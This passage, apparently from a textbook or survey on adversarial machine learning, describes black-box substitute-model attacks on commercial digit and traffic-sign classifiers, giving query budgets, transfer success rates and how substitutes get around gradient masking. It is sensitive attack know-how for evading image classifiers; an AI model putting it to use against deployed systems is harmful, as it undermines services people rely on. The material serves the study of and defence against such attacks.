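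The dataset doubles in each round, so n initial images require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Starting from 100 images, the total is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow the growth, Papernot and colleagues generated new images from only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, which cut the ten-round total to 3,600.

The researchers tested the method on digit classifiers that three companies trained for them automatically. On MetaMind's service, a substitute that began with 150 MNIST test images classified only 81.20% of digits correctly. Adversarial images generated from it with the fast gradient sign method, at ε = 0.3, still fooled MetaMind's network 84.24% of the time. When the substitute began instead with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%.

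The experiments on Amazon and Google compared two substitute models, a neural network and a simpler logistic regression. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural | Amazon, logistic | Google, neural | Google, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
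| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why 800 queries were enough to copy it. Both services misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, and a change of 0.3 to every pixel is easy to see.

The great advantage of a substitute is that the attacker needs only one set of queries for all the images. The 800 queries were enough for 10,000 adversarial images, less than a tenth of a query each, whereas gradient estimation needs new queries for every image. But the attacker has little control over which label the target assigns. As Papernot and colleagues raised ε, MetaMind's network came to label most of the images as 4 or 8, whatever the original digit.

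Transfer is also less reliable on harder tasks. When the target was a network that recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign, adversarial images fooled the substitutes at least 98.98% of the time but the target only 64% to 69%. Combey and colleagues later used the same augmentation on traffic signs and made the adversarial images with versions of JSMA. When they changed 5% of the features, 68% to 78% of the images fooled the target, depending on the version.

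A substitute can also get around gradient masking, because it has useful gradients even if the target does not. Papernot and colleagues trained one target on fast-gradient-sign images with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Images made with the target's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while images made with the substitute's gradients fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained the target with ε = 0.3 instead, the substitute's images fooled it only 1.31% of the time. They made these images with a single gradient step, so the low rate does not measure how the network would fare against an attack that repeats the step.
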